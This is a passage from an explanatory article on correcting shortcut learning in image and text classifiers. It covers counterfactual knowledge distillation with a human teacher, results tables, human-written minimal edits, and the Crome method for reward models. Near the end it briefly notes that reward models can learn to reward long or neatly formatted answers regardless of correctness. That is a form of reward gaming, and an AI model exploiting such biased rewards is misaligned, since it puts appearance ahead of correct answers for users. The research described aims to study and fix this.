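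The training also relies only on the data to define what a class looks like. A counterfactual that adds a watermark to a pear makes it more like the real apple photographs in one respect, so comparing it with them won't teach the classifier to ignore watermarks, and someone who knows what an apple is has to teach it that.

### A teacher who can reject the counterfactual

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) adds such a person to the training loop. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. Researchers use his name for classifiers that rely on shortcuts.

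Their case came from toxicology, where experts count egg follicles in images of rat ovaries. A primordial follicle has a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg, and a growing one has more. Growing follicles are usually also larger, but size doesn't define the stage. Heat maps of the pixels that mattered to an accurate detector suggested that it wasn't using the cell layers, but didn't show what it used instead. Counterfactuals for a classifier trained on the same follicles revealed that the cue was size, because the search turned "primordial" into "growing" by enlarging the follicle without adding cells.

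The method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses that picture as follows:

1. The teacher sees the original follicle next to the enlarged one, which the classifier now labels "growing".
2. She judges whether the follicle has really become a growing one. It still has a single layer of cells, so she rejects the counterfactual.
3. The enlarged follicle goes into the training data with the label "primordial".
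4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged dataset, and the search produces new counterfactuals for her to judge.

The rejected picture is a near miss for "growing" because it is as large as a typical growing follicle and lacks only the extra cells. In Winston's lesson, the teacher had to think of the non-example herself. Here the classifier's mistake supplies it and the teacher only has to recognise it, so she needs to know about follicles but not about machine learning. She doesn't have to know beforehand that size is the problem.

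A rough calculation shows why this works. The version of the dataset that the researchers published later has 776 small primordial follicles, 155 large primordial, 117 small growing and 459 large growing. A rule that looks only at size classifies 1,235 of the 1,507 correctly, or 82%. If each of those 1,235 follicles yields one rejected counterfactual, enlarged or shrunk but with its true label, the size rule gets every new image wrong. Its accuracy falls to 1,235 of 2,742, or 45%, while a rule that counts cells still classifies all of them correctly.

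After three rounds of 100 counterfactuals each, the search had begun to remove granulosa cells when it turned growing follicles into primordial ones. The classifier's smallest change was now closer to the one an expert would make.

The best picture for teaching goes a little past the smallest change that flips the label. Bender and colleagues continue the search until the classifier is 80% confident in the new label, because an example right on the decision boundary hardly moves the boundary when they retrain. In the threshold-on-a-line problem, the teacher could place her two examples as close together as she liked because she knew where the true threshold was. A counterfactual shows only where the classifier has put its boundary, and if that boundary is wrong, an example well beyond it corrects more.

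They also propose a score called feedback accuracy, the share of new counterfactuals that the teacher accepts. Accuracy on held-out data can't reveal a shortcut if the held-out data contain it too. In one test on portraits, feedback accuracy and the classifier's true accuracy rose together while held-out accuracy fell. Feedback accuracy comes closer than any other score in this field to measuring whether a person and a classifier agree about which small changes alter the class.

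### How well the loop works

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the method a better counterfactual search, SCE, and tests it more broadly. The first four datasets in the table have 1,000 images each, and in all four the class is strongly linked to a shortcut. The scores are the average accuracy over four groups (each class with and without the shortcut), so a classifier that uses only the shortcut scores about 50%. The rival method, RR-ClArC, penalises the classifier for responding to a direction in its internal features that represents the shortcut.

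| Class and shortcut | Before | RR-ClArC | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue, colour cast of the hospital's slides | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle stage, follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

RR-ClArC had the advantage of perfect labels for the shortcut, but distillation had an advantage too. In most of these tests, its teacher was a second network trained on data without the shortcut, and anyone who had such data would simply train the classifier on them. In a smaller test on the squares, a human teacher also improved the classifier. A teacher who answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the extra images.

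Distillation came first on six of nine datasets in the comparison by Delzer and Bender, but this is not independent confirmation. Both of them worked on the 2025 paper, and five of the nine distillation scores are identical to those in the table. The two papers also give different starting scores for follicles (65.9% and 72.5%), so the gain there is either 18 points or 11. Of the four new results, distillation won two, narrowly lost one, and had no effect on the last.

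On the second version of the tumour data, where the loop failed, Delzer and Bender looked through the counterfactuals and found that some changed the structure of the cells and others mostly changed the colour. They couldn't tell what was wrong with the counterfactuals, because they aren't pathologists and nobody knows what the ideal counterfactual of a tissue sample looks like. The loop depends on a teacher who can see the difference and say whether it matters. A teacher can do that for a beard or a copyright tag, but may not be able to when people are using a classifier because the evidence is hard to see.

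The outcome also depends on the search. If the search returned an invisible pattern, the teacher would say that the class hadn't changed, the image would go back into training with its old label, and the loop would amount to adversarial training. This may partly explain why results vary so much with the search method. On the squares, ACE and DiME brought no improvement, while SCE raised the score from 51.1% to 94.5%.

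Bender and Morik reduce the slow work of judging thousands of pairs by grouping the edits according to the component they change, so that the teacher judges a whole group at once. With 10 components, 5 classifiers and 100 counterfactuals for each combination, she would make 10 judgements instead of 5,000. On the squares, their method generated about 64 counterfactuals a second, while SCE took 50 seconds to generate one. Their method closed 83% of the gap to perfect accuracy, compared with 89% for SCE, with help from a network trained on the four properties that define the images.

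### Minimal edits written by people

With text, a person can write the near miss herself. In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton asked online workers to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences in which one may follow from the other. The workers were told to change as little as possible while making a different label correct, and the researchers called the result counterfactually augmented data. Classifiers trained only on the original texts did badly on the edited ones, and those trained only on the edited texts did badly on the originals. Classifiers trained on both did well on both, and relied less on irrelevant cues such as a film's genre.

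These edits flip the true label, so they teach the classifier where people place the boundary between labels. But they don't target any particular classifier's mistakes. A worker who changes "engaging" to "dull" doesn't know whether the classifier already handles those words correctly.

In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues used the same kind of edit for testing. They asked experts on ten language datasets to make small, meaningful changes to test examples, and most of the changes altered the right answer. They called each group of variants a contrast set. Models did worse on contrast sets than on the original tests, by as much as 25% in some cases. Unlike a search for counterfactuals, these edits can expose differences that a model ignores, just as drawing the stroke that turns a 3 into an 8 can.

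Training on minimal edits can teach a classifier to ignore features that matter, because each edit may leave some of them unchanged. Suppose a dataset has 100 positive reviews that call the plot engaging and the acting good, and 100 negative ones that call the plot dull and the acting bad. The workers reverse each review's label by changing only the word about the plot. This adds 100 negative reviews that praise the acting and 100 positive ones that criticise it. Praise for the acting now appears equally often with each label, so a classifier can learn to ignore the acting and then have no basis for classifying a review that discusses nothing else.

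In 2022, Nitish Joshi and He He found that training on people's edits to sound features could keep a model from learning other sound features that nobody had edited. The edits could also strengthen shortcuts already in the data. For example, if people often reverse a sentence's meaning by inserting "not", the word becomes an even better predictor of one label. Joshi and He concluded that the edits need to be more varied, much as the arch lesson needed more than one near miss.

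More recent work applies the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. A reward model may learn to give long or neatly formatted answers high scores, whether or not they are correct. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) presents Crome, a method that trains reward models on two kinds of edited answer pairs. In the first kind, the answers differ in one quality that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and the model learns to prefer the better answer. In the second, they differ mainly in things that shouldn't matter, and the model learns to score them equally. The first kind are near misses. The second, like the arch with the painted top, show which differences to ignore. Crome raised average accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 5.4%.

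A language model chooses the qualities and writes the edits, which makes it easy to produce many different ones. But the reward model then learns what counts as changing a single quality from the language model's edits, and a person might find that an answer edited for accuracy has also become longer or more cautious.
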